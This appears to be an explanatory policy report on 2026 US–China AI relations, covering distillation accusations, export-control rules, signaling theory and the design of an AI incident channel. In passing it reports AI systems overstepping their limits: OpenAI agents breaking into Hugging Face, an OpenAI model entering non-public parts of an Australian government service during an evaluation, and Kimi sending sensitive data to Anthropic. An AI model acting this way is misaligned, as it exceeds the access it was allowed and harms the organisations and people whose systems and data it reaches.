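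According to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), Kratsios also made the more concrete allegation that Moonshot had violated American export controls by using Nvidia chips to develop Kimi K3, and neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had responded publicly by late July. In September the security agencies said Moonshot had also trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only in June, so if the charge is true, Moonshot must have done this late in training.

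On 21 July Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese model makers, as SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported. He was also preparing to lead the American side in the talks on AI risk.

Many American technology companies disliked the idea of a ban because they used Chinese models, which were cheap and nearly as good as American ones. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, pointed out that a ban would be almost impossible to enforce once people could download the parameters. *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3* adds that a ban would do little for cybersecurity, since everyone outside the United States could still use the models, and that it could undo progress in safety talks with Beijing.

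David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump on AI, said the leading American laboratories already had a "duopoly" in model revenue and wanted the government to remove their open competitors. In *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), Chinese experts said Washington feared losing its technological monopoly. Both Sacks and the Chinese experts suspected that security was partly a cover for commercial interests, though he was protecting American competition and they were defending China's companies.

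In November, after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said on CNBC that attackers were already using "dangerous" Chinese models. Outsiders can't test this charge without knowing which models and attacks he meant. It is plausible, because criminals can use open-weight models without any company monitoring what they do. But that is also true of American open-weight models, so the charge is better evidence of a problem with open weights than with China.

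The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also complicates his account. Hugging Face said it had used GLM 5.2 in its defence, according to *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3*. That model is made by the Beijing company Zhipu, better known abroad as Z.AI. Seven weeks later, American agencies accused Zhipu and five other companies of distillation.

### China's charge of containment

Beijing mainly accuses Washington of using technology controls to hold China back, whatever Washington says about security. Much of the evidence comes from American officials' own statements. After the May summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the United States had to preserve its areas of dominance. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that he thought it would be "dumb" to sell its best technology to "a country that could reverse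 engineer it and leapfrog it". Bessent has called it "of utmost importance" for America to keep its lead.

The two governments therefore agree that Washington wants to stay ahead of China in AI, but disagree about whether that is legitimate. American officials think any advance by Chinese companies would benefit China's armed forces and hackers, so they see a lead in AI as a form of security. In Beijing's view, the same policy denies Chinese hospitals and factories a technology they need, on the grounds that soldiers might use it too.

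China's complaint about a monopoly over computing power is harder to reconcile with its own conduct over Nvidia's H200 chip. By May the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any by the end of the month. Beijing was partly responsible for the delay. The Fudan University scholars explained why China disliked the conditions on the American licences. Part of the revenue had to go to the American government, and the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears that someone might tamper with them or install a back door.

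American security officials have the same fear about Chinese models. Both sides worry about what the other could hide, but neither has publicly shown that the other hid anything. An agreed method for inspecting chips and models might reduce these fears, but each government would have to let the other's experts closely examine products it considers strategic.

China also complains that American AI companies face too little oversight. The state-linked account Yuyuantantian made this charge in its August attack on Anthropic. Of China's complaints, this is the closest to the subject of the talks, and Washington had no strong answer to it while its testing of frontier models was still voluntary.

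On 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing, Anthropic also gave its Chinese critics new grounds for criticism by publishing a report on the contest for AI leadership in 2028. The company warned that Chinese laboratories could come within a few months of American ones by exploiting gaps in export controls, renting computers overseas and distilling American models. The Fudan scholars described the report as a call for measures to slow China's AI development. The American government acted on overseas computing six months later.

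### The November rule on rented computing

A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's best chips may still be able to use them without bringing them into China. For example, it can rent time at a data centre in Malaysia, send its training data over the internet, and download the finished model.

On Sunday 15 November, BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, announced an interim final rule to prevent this. An agency can put this kind of rule into force before dealing with public comments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by an American law firm, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips that a data centre uses to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia,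 Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many buyers that belong to American companies.

BIS filed the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. American politics probably explains some of the timing. Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that the rule followed closer scrutiny of chip exports after an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia. According to Morrison Foerster, observers also expected Congress to examine the administration's record on smuggled chips. But the officials who chose the date must have known about the summit, and they evidently decided the rule would not seriously harm it.

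BIS said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies seldom credit their rules to another department so openly. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, told his New York audience on 10 November that he wanted "a constructive relationship on the basis of balance and reciprocity", according to ChinaTechNews. The government published the controls five days later.

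Until then, Washington could present the AI talks and the chip controls as separate matters handled by separate departments. Greer had said in September that the New York talks did not cover chips. That separation is now harder to maintain because Bessent, He Lifeng's counterpart in the talks on shared risks, also leads the department that wrote the latest restrictions. He Lifeng may decide to bargain with Bessent over both together. This would revive the idea of trading chips for safety commitments, which Washington rejected in 2024.

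The rule also affects countries that have no part in the dispute, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. All four belong to APEC, whose leaders were meeting in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. Data centres in these countries may lose Chinese customers, and many of the countries' own companies now need American permission to buy advanced chips. American diplomats had spent part of the year asking other countries for help against distillation, and the new licences are unlikely to make South-East Asian governments more willing to help.

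Reports from Shenzhen described new friction over the rule, but Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport and held the meeting. China's September threat of countermeasures concerned action against Chinese AI companies on the pretext of distillation. BIS justified the rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing controls, so the threat did not clearly apply, and Beijing could refrain from retaliating without obviously breaking its word. Scholars at Fudan University had called chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue, and by that standard the United States did badly in November.

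### Did the accusations interrupt the talks?

There is no public record of either government cancelling a scheduled meeting on AI because of an accusation. The table lists the main accusations and restrictions of 2026 alongside the contacts that followed.

| Accusation or restriction | Next contact on AI or between the leaders |
|---|---|
| 23 April: Kratsios signs the distillation memorandum | 13–15 May: Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to hold a dialogue |
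| 20–21 July: officials reportedly discuss curbs on Chinese models, and Bessent threatens sanctions | 20 September: Bessent and He discuss AI in New York |
| 8 September: US agencies name six Chinese companies | 20 September: the same New York meeting, twelve days later |
| 15–19 November: the US announces the remote-access rule and puts it into force | 19 November: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
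| 20 November: Bessent calls Chinese models "dangerous" | Mid-December: Trump and Xi due to meet in Miami |

Both governments limited the damage. Neither the April memorandum nor the September warning imposed a penalty. In April, Chan suggested that Trump might not want to "rock the boat" before his trip to Beijing. The Chinese commerce ministry put its complaint and its offer to talk in the same statement. The remote-access rule did harm Chinese companies, but it appeared so close to the summit that Xi could not have retaliated without embarrassing himself as host.

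The accusations could still have caused delays. The talks planned for early summer slipped to September during the arguments about Kimi K3, although China's unanswered questions about the agenda explain that delay at least as well. The remote-access rule came out in mid-November, when the next exchange was due. That exchange appears to have been delayed, possibly because of the rule, but neither government has linked the two.

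The quarrel may have affected what the two governments could discuss more than whether they met. Any serious version of the protocol on non-state actors that Bessent promised in May would have to cover open-weight models, including several of China's strongest. But by September, American officials had spent two months threatening the companies that make those Chinese models. A Chinese negotiator would have had trouble telling a safety proposal about open-weight models from another attempt to suppress Chinese competitors. This may help explain why the September agreement left those models out.

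## What can a public warning do that a private message cannot?

A government that wants safety and one that wants to hold its rival back can make the same proposal, so the rival can't infer the motive from the proposal alone. Political scientists have studied this problem for decades, mostly by looking at crises that could end in war, and they disagree about whether making a message public makes it more believable.

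A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, so that an insincere speaker could make it as easily as a sincere one. A costly signal is a statement or act by which an insincere speaker would lose more than a sincere one. Xi's remark that AI must stay under human control is close to cheap talk, because hardly any leader would lose anything by saying it.

### An example with numbers

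Suppose the United States and China must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to restrain their AI companies or let them race. Higher numbers in the table mean better outcomes.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 4 each | US 0, China 3 |
| US races | US 3, China 0 | 2 each |

Both countries prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but a country that restrains alone gets the worst result. Let p be the United States' estimate of the chance that China will restrain. The average payoff to the United States is then 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Restraint is the better choice only if 4p > 2 + p, so p must be above 2/3. An American president who puts the chance at 60% will race, even though he would prefer that both countries hold back.

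A message from Beijing can change his decision only by changing p. Suppose he initially thinks there is a 50% chance that China is sincere, and assumes that only a sincere China would show restraint. If sincere and insincere governments are equally likely to make a statement, hearing it leaves his estimate at 50%.

Now suppose that 90% of sincere governments would make a certain statement, but only 30% of insincere ones would. Out of 100 governments, half of them sincere, 45 sincere and 15 insincere ones would make it. If Beijing makes the statement, the chance that it is sincere is 45 out of 60, or 75%, and the president should show restraint. If Beijing stays silent, the chance falls to 12.5%, because only 5 of the 40 silent governments are sincere.

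The same statement has much less effect when trust is low. If a president's trust starts at 20%, it rises to only 43% after the statement, and the president still races. China has to make the same calculation about the United States, so convincing one side is not enough.

If the payoff from racing alone is 5 instead of 3, no message helps. Even if the president knew that China would show restraint, he would get 5 by racing and only 4 by showing restraint too.

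Nobody knows the real payoffs, but American officials have given some hints. In June, Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Someone who believes this would score restraining alone far below 0. At −10, for example, the chance that China restrains would have to exceed 92% for American restraint to be worthwhile, and the statement that raised it to 75% would fall well short.

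Bessent's remarks are about the fear of losing and don't show how much he would value a lead if China held back, which decides between 3 and 5. Trump's view is no clearer. He has resisted calls to slow AI development because slowing down would help China catch up, according to ABC News' *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). He may doubt that China would slow down too, or he may want the lead even if it did.

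### How publicity makes a threat believable

The standard argument for speaking in public comes from Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). Fearon models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down suffers political damage at home or abroad for going back on a public statement, which Fearon calls an audience cost. This damage grows as the public confrontation continues, so each leader can learn how much the other really cares from how long the other persists.

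In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. He therefore expected democracies to signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states. If he is right, Beijing should learn more from an American president's public threat than Washington does from a Chinese leader's.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) compares two ways leaders can make a signal credible. They can tie their hands by making a public commitment that voters would punish them for dropping, or sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilising troops. In the model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands. But tying their hands also creates a greater risk of war, because a leader whom voters would punish for backing down may be unable to do so when he should.

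These models are about threats to use force. The public warnings about AI in 2026 were mostly accusations, descriptions of a danger or promises to cooperate, and few committed anyone to act by a certain date. Audience costs can apply to a promise as well as a threat, but only if the audience can tell when the speaker has broken it.

### What secrecy is good for

A private message exposes the sender to less punishment, so it should be less believable. But *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) showed that a private threat can be as compelling as a fully credible public one when the receiver has a domestic audience as well as the sender. A leader who gives way to a public threat looks weak at home and may prefer to fight. If the threat is private, he can give way without anyone noticing. Kurizaki illustrated this with an old dispute over the Alaskan border.

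A private message can also be informative because sending it might damage a relationship. States often negotiate over many subjects at once, and a threat over one can harm talks on the others. A government that cares little about an issue will avoid that risk. For this reason, Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that even a threat that requires no sacrifice to make can be informative, in public or in private. The argument fits Bessent and He Lifeng, who deal with each other on tariffs and farm goods as well as AI.

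Besides threatening a rival, a government may want to convince it that it means no harm. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, explains why such a promise can be believable even when made in secret. Leaders make secret promises when they face strong opposition at home. The rival could hurt them by revealing the secret, and their willingness to take that risk makes the promise believable. Her cases are Richard Nixon's private assurances to China's leaders in 1972 and the secret Israeli–Palestinian talks that led to the Oslo agreement of 1993.

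An American official who privately offered China better chips in return for safety commitments would be in a similar position. Many members of Congress would be furious if they found out, and Beijing could make sure they did. The offer would be credible because it would be dangerous for the official to make.

Eric Min, a political scientist then at Stanford University, argued that the talks between Trump and Kim Jong Un of North Korea were harder to keep private because the leaders themselves were involved. Leaders are more likely to posture in public if they meet before their officials have privately settled the details. On AI, Bessent and He at least met four days before their presidents did in September.

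### Do leaders really pay for empty threats?

The main empirical challenge comes from Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*. They looked for audience costs in crises since 1945, including Suez, the Sino-Indian War, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. They give four reasons:

- Leaders think it unwise to commit themselves clearly, so they leave loopholes.
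- Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said.
- Voters who care about national honour will resent weakness whether or not the leader made a threat.
- Authoritarian governments on the receiving end do not see the domestic pressure that is supposed to make the threat believable.

Audience costs played a secondary part in a few cases, where the public was hawkish before the leader made a threat. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader simply for failing to carry out a threat.

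Historical cases are limited evidence about audience costs, the political penalties leaders face for backing down from public threats. If these costs are high, leaders will avoid bluffing, and historians will rarely see a leader penalized. Statistical work has tried to estimate the costs indirectly. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* finds that higher audience costs for both countries would make lasting peace more likely in 80% of pairs of countries, partly because countries avoid starting disputes with opponents whose threats are credible. But it also finds that leaders face a smaller penalty for backing down when their country has an international rival, as the United States and China each do.

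Events in 2026 fit Snyder and Borghard's account better than Fearon's. Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese model makers in July, and American agencies accused six of those companies in September without announcing a penalty. Nobody in Washington appears to have suffered politically for threatening sanctions and then announcing none. China's statements commit it to just as little. After the American chip rule in November, Beijing promised "necessary measures" (Stan, 2026, *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*). The phrase names no measure and no date, so Beijing could respond in almost any way, or not at all, without contradicting itself.

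A rival can also make it easier for a government to back down. *Untying Hands* reports experiments in which a counterthreat, a reassurance or an appeal to shared norms reduced public disapproval of backing down. China's commerce ministry may have done something like this in a September statement that both threatened countermeasures and offered to keep talking.

### How rivals can reassure each other

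Two governments that both want restraint but doubt each other, as in the table of payoffs, need reassurance more than threats. Kydd (2000) shows in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that costly signals can provide it if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. His main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who made large and often one-sided military withdrawals from Europe in the late 1980s. An expansionist Soviet leader would have given up much more by making those withdrawals.

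*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes and tests a later version of Kydd's model. Two states meet twice, first over a smaller matter and then over a larger one. If its rival cooperates, a benign state prefers to cooperate too, while a hostile state prefers to exploit the rival, like a country that earns 5 by racing alone.

Whether the first step works as a signal depends on its size. If it is very small, a hostile state will behave well at first so that it can exploit its rival later, and its good behaviour is not evidence that it is benign. If it is very large, a benign state will not dare to go first. At some sizes in between, only benign states cooperate. With the payoffs that Yoder and Haynes use, the first step must be worth between 50% and 100% of the second if each state sees a 25% chance that its rival is benign, and between 20% and 25% if each sees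 a 10% chance. A suitable step exists at every level of trust, but when trust is low the step must be small and the right size is easy to miss.

In the laboratory, benign players recognised each other best when the first stakes were intermediate, as Kydd predicted. But they cooperated much less often than the model implied, even the best signals left them unsure, and low initial trust did more damage than Kydd expected. Presidents have more information and advisers than the players did, but they also have more to lose, so there is little reason to expect them to be more trusting.

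By Kydd's standard, the September agreement to exchange views on AI was probably too small a first step, because a government that intended to race could also attend the meetings.

### Four kinds of message between Washington and Beijing

The theory is easier to judge against particular messages, so the table lists who heard each one and what the sender would lose by backing down.

| Message | Who hears it | Cost of backing down |
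|---|---|---|
| Public accusation before a summit, such as the September charge against six Chinese companies | Both publics, the companies, American developers and other governments | Low for Washington, which announced no penalty; high for Beijing, where a change of conduct would look like a confession |
| Private proposal announced afterwards, such as Bessent's alert system | He Lifeng and his colleagues first, then everyone | Low for Washington; before it replied, Beijing risked looking either obstructive or obedient |
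| Joint statement without verification, such as the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons | Everyone, including Russia | Low unless somebody discovers the breach |
| Costly restraint, such as Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model | Competitors, investors, staff and both governments | Low, since the company can resume training, but it cannot recover the lost weeks |

American developers could learn what to look for from the public accusation, but not from a private message to Beijing. The accusation was weaker as a signal to Beijing. In July, analysts warned that public pressure could sour the coming summit (Yang, 2026, *Will Donald Trump's China squeeze for summit leverage actually work?*). But by August, other analysts expected that only a major breach of one side's core interests would stop it (The Star, 2026, *Will latest trade 'speed bump' slow China-US ties*).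 If both governments knew that the summit was fairly safe, the accusation risked little, and by Trager's logic it was weak evidence of how strongly Washington felt. The chip rule was stronger evidence, because it is likely to cost American companies some sales.

In July, Beijing also publicly accused Washington of misusing its power by blacklisting more than 60 Chinese companies after the goodwill of the May summit, as Seth (2026) reported in *China accuses US of ignoring Trump, Xi rapport and targeting Chinese firms*.

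Bessent made his alert proposal to He in private and described it to reporters the same day, before Beijing had answered. China could therefore no longer accept, refuse or amend the idea out of public view. China accepted a version within a week, so the publicity did no obvious harm. It may have helped, since a government that says AI must stay under control would find it awkward to refuse a warning line. China also publicizes its private messages. The Star's *China voices 'serious concern' over new US curbs in trade talks* (2026) reports that China raised "serious concern" about new American restrictions in a high-level call around the start of August, then made the complaint public.

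On 3 October, Bessent said that the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state actors for cyber or biological threats, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. Neither government mentioned these subjects in its September text. He also said that the Chinese "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are". Americans learned more about the talks from his remarks than from the official texts, but Chinese officials now have a reason to be careful about what they admit to him.

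The Lima statement revealed almost nothing about the signers' intentions, since a government planning to automate its nuclear forces could have signed it as easily as one that was not. Signing did have a downside for China, because it exposed a difference with Russia. *Costly Concealment* (2022) uses a formal model to argue that a cooperative public line also reassures by itself, because the deception hampers a state that keeps one up while secretly preparing a hostile policy. For example, a nuclear power that hid an automated launch system from its own officers would have trouble training them to work with it.

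Vague wording weakens even this effect, because neither public can punish a breach if the governments disagree about what they promised. Some analysts think Washington and Beijing understand the phrase "constructive strategic stability" quite differently, according to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026).

A company's delay comes closest to a sunk cost, because an insincere company would be reluctant to give up weeks of training. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek found through experiments that signals of this general kind improve credibility when the costs are high. But Beijing cannot easily check what happens inside an American laboratory, and other American companies can keep training, so Anthropic's delay is at most evidence about Anthropic.

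Governments have also shown some restraint that required sacrifice, though not over AI models. After the Busan meeting, Washington suspended its rule on the affiliates of restricted companies, and China suspended new export controls on rare earths. ChinaFile noted in September 2026 that the arrangement ran for only one year and had an uncertain future. Each side could quickly see whether the other was complying, which would be much harder with AI training. But each also held back because the other could retaliate, so their restraint is little evidence of what either would do without that threat.

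### Why AI is difficult for the theory

The formal models treat a state as a single player that knows its own intentions and controls its own choices. In AI, private companies hold much of the information and make many of the choices. Bessent told Axios in October that the administration could step in if a laboratory ignored the dangers of a model, but that responsibility lay with the people who work there. Bessent could therefore sincerely promise He Lifeng restraint and be wrong about what an American company was already training. Beijing has more control over its companies, but it cannot recall an open-weight model after publication.

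A public warning about a model's dangers also advertises its power. When Anthropic announced what Mythos could do, it told defenders to hurry, but it also told customers, investors and generals that it had built something powerful. A company might publish the same announcement out of fear or to boast, which helps to explain why Beijing at first suspected hype. Bessent's warning in October could also be read in two ways. He described Chinese models as "80%, 90% as powerful" as American ones and without guardrails, and some foreign buyers may have taken this as a reason to buy them.

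A country that discovers a dangerous new ability in one of its models has a reason to keep quiet about it. A private warning would show its rival what is possible, and a public warning would show everyone else as well. A government's silence is therefore poor evidence that it has found no such danger.

A warning, unlike a promise, can also change the payoffs. If a country expects a payoff of 5 from racing alone, no assurance from its rival will persuade it to hold back. Evidence that it could lose control of its own model might lower that 5 to 3, and then assurances would start to matter. Bessent told Axios that something like this had happened in China. He said an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic had helped to make "the Chinese realize that this is a very powerful technology". This is one negotiator's account of the other side's thinking,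 and it supports the American case for talks.

Even if he is right, Beijing may have different dangers in mind. Brown reports that China's spy chief warned in September that AI could contribute to "cognitive" warfare against the government and threaten political stability. A government with these fears could sincerely want to restrain AI, but by tightening control of chatbot output rather than slowing training.

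## How would a channel for AI incidents work?

As of 5 December 2026, each government has published only one sentence about the incident channel, saying that the two countries agreed to establish it. Bessent added on 10 November that each government would use it to promptly warn the other about serious incidents with its own country's models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He described the channel as not yet set up, and there is no public sign that officials have tested or used it.

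Neither government has said publicly how serious an incident would have to be to trigger an alert, which offices would send and receive it, what it would contain, or whether the receiver would have to reply. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as summarised by EconoTimes, that the two countries also lack a shared idea of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The United States seems unlikely to accept strict duties. Kratsios wrote on X after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

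Some of the missing details may exist in private, and some, such as a duty officer's phone number, don't need to be public. But the governments could not keep a working definition of an incident secret for long, because engineers at AI companies, hospitals and power stations would be the first to notice an incident and would need to know what to report.

### Four earlier channels

Washington and Moscow set up their direct line in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown that ordinary diplomacy was too slow. Soviet diplomats in Washington had relied on a telegraph messenger to get their reports home, according to Lawfare. The new line was a teleprinter rather than a telephone, which gave leaders time to think and translators an exact text. President Lyndon Johnson used it in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, during the Arab–Israeli war. He told Moscow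 that the American aircraft heading for the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war.

American and Soviet warships used to shadow each other so closely that some collided. Under a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, captains had to keep their distance, signal their intentions and stop practising attacks on the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to go through the latest incidents, and they kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when Washington broke off many other contacts. Both crews had usually seen what happened, which helped, but after an AI incident the developer may have the only full record.

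In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open nuclear risk reduction centres in their capitals. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes the present centres as a secure, round-the-clock link for messages about arms control agreements. Their staff pass on facts and leave negotiation to others. They have exchanged thousands of short, formatted notices, for example about missile launches, and this routine traffic keeps both offices in practice. When President Barack Obama's administration used the same link in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election, the link's reliability did not make the accusation more persuasive, and Moscow gave a noncommittal answer.

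Obama's 2015 understanding with Xi on hacking is closest in subject to the AI channel. The two leaders promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, or knowingly support such theft. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, and created a hotline for requests that stalled. The security company FireEye found fewer break-ins by groups based in China, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. In 2018 a senior NSA official said publicly that China was violating the understanding. The hotline could not settle the recurring argument over who had carried out a particular intrusion, and an AI channel will probably run into the same argument.

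### Why Beijing left American calls unanswered

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal by Elmgren and Koh from the policy institute IAPS, lists occasions when such hotlines failed. China did not answer American calls in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, or in April 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans aboard the surveillance plane for eleven days.

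In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was spying, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even when Beijing is willing to talk, a call on the defence line requires 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh. An AI agent could finish an attack long before the call began.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University attributes some of the silence to how Beijing makes decisions. Nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer", she wrote in an article quoted by AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). An unanswered call may therefore mean only that Chinese officials don't have instructions yet, but the American caller can't distinguish this from hostility.

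Beijing has political reasons too. In 1999 it did not believe the bombing was a mistake, and a leader who took the call would have had to listen to an explanation he rejected while crowds protested outside the American embassy. Chinese strategists have also long argued that crisis lines encourage the United States to send ships and aircraft close to China, much as a seat belt may encourage someone to drive faster. They could make the same argument about AI, because an American company that can count on its government to explain away an accident over a private line has slightly less reason to prevent one.

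Elmgren and Koh try to avoid these problems by putting the channel in civilian agencies and limiting it to dangers that both countries share, such as criminal misuse, malfunctions and stolen models. This would help if a criminal gang misused a model, because neither government would have to defend the gang. It would help much less if an American company's model broke into a Chinese network, because Washington would again be calling Beijing, as in 1999, to say that something American had accidentally done serious damage.

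*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a related IAPS proposal by Godek and Elmgren, is modeled on the two countries' military talks on maritime safety, because regular meetings on a narrow subject can last. But China cancelled a round of those talks in August 2022 to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the two sides did not meet again in that format until 2024. A channel built on this model would probably work for years and then stop during a crisis over Taiwan, when the two governments might need it most.

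### Noticing an incident

Engineers at the developer or the victim will usually notice an incident first. Governments have few ways to detect one themselves, and Al-Sayed points out that some of this year's break-ins became known only because the companies reported them. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

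The US government must either rely on companies to report incidents voluntarily or require them to do so. If reporting is voluntary, the government may first hear of a break-in by an American model from Beijing. A legal deadline would have to be short enough for an emergency. SB 53, a 2025 Californian law, gave large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, and 24 hours if people were in immediate danger. Even 24 hours would be too slow to explain an attack that was still going on. No reporting rule can fully cover private copies of open-weight models.

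Al-Sayed concludes that a channel is pointless without regulation that makes the companies accountable to the state. Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting inside both countries is poor but would start building a channel anyway, since the risks are growing quickly and the work takes time. They have the better argument, provided that officials can also use the channel to ask questions. A Chinese official who has found an intruder could then ask Washington about it without waiting for an American company to file a report, and American officials would learn from the question where to look.

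Bessent described a government using the channel to warn the other about its own models, but not to ask, "Is this yours?" Asking matters when the side about to act is the one with the faulty AI. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report that falsely claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to a CNN report cited in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026). Beijing could not have sent a warning because it had no way of knowing about the mistake. Washington could have asked about the cargo, though the question would have revealed which ship it was watching.

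### Deciding whether to send an alert

Officials who learn of an incident need a threshold for telling the other government. The proposals made in 2026 differ considerably on which real events would be reported, as the July break-in at Hugging Face shows.

| Proposed threshold | Who proposed it | Would the Hugging Face break-in have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI incident that could threaten national security | Bessent | Unclear, since the victim was a private company |
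| A sudden event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response | Elmgren and Koh | Probably not |
| An unusual AI operation that the other side could mistake for a deliberate attack | Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University | No, because China was not the target |

Elmgren and Koh presumably set their threshold to keep the channel free for emergencies, but it may be too high, because it excludes the clearest example so far of AI agents escaping control. The break-in was a warning about what similar agents could do elsewhere, and Beijing had reason to want to know about it.

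*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank Center for American Progress, takes up the phrase "genuine security threat" from the Chinese state-linked post of 30 August. It proposes that the two governments define such a threat narrowly at first and widen the definition later. In the proposal, a threat that meets the definition would trigger a slowdown in AI development, but the same definition could also be used for alerts.

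Even a narrow definition of an AI incident may take years to settle. A 2022 American law requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks, but four years later what they must report was still not settled, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). That law involved only one government and its own companies, so a definition that the United States and China must both accept could take longer.

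Secrecy makes it especially hard to define an incident by a model's abilities. Asia Society explains that the American test for dangerous hacking ability is classified because a published threshold could reveal something about American cyber operations. American negotiators therefore can't simply share the threshold with China. The two sides could avoid this problem by defining an incident by its effects, such as a hospital losing its records or an agent entering a foreign government's network.

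Such a definition would suit some dangers better than others. Tsinghua University's CISS, a research centre on international security, suggests organising the dialogue around misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and systemic risks. An alert line suits misuse and malfunctions, which can happen quickly, better than systemic risks, which usually build up slowly. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, want definitions to cover patterns of incidents as well as single events. Ten minor break-ins by one model could together deserve an alert even if none would alone. But someone would need data on all ten to see the pattern, and the victims may never have been in contact with each other.

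A stricter threshold for sharing alerts reduces false alarms but increases the number of serious incidents that go unreported. Suppose American companies report 1,000 suspicious events a year, and ten are serious enough to concern Beijing. With a loose threshold, officials pass on nine of the ten, but also 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Of the roughly 59 alerts Beijing receives, about 85% are false alarms. With a strict threshold, officials pass on six of the ten and only 0.5% of the rest, or about five. More than half of those 11 alerts are real, but Beijing isn't told about four serious incidents.

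These numbers are invented, and the better choice depends on how the receiver reacts. Fifty false alarms a year do little harm if duty officers in Beijing can check each one in ten minutes, but if each one reaches the Politburo, the leaders will soon ignore the alerts. Elmgren and Koh propose three tiers for using the channel. Such tiers would let officials send doubtful cases as routine notices and keep the alarm for clear ones.

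### Writing and authenticating the message

Jiang wants each government to be able to explain strange behaviour by one of its AI systems, for example as an accident, an unauthorised act, or something officials are still investigating. A useful first alert could also include when the incident began, which systems it has affected, whether it is still going on, what the sender has done to stop it, and whom to call. A fixed form, like those at the nuclear centres, would save time and reduce translation errors. Elmgren and Koh suggest basing the form on existing international templates for recording AI incidents.

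The sender has to decide how much technical detail to include. A Chinese hospital can protect itself faster if the Americans explain exactly how the agent got in. But the explanation could help Chinese intelligence break into other organisations with the same flaw. A sensible compromise is to send the signs of an intrusion first, such as the network addresses the agent used, and describe the flaw once a fix exists.

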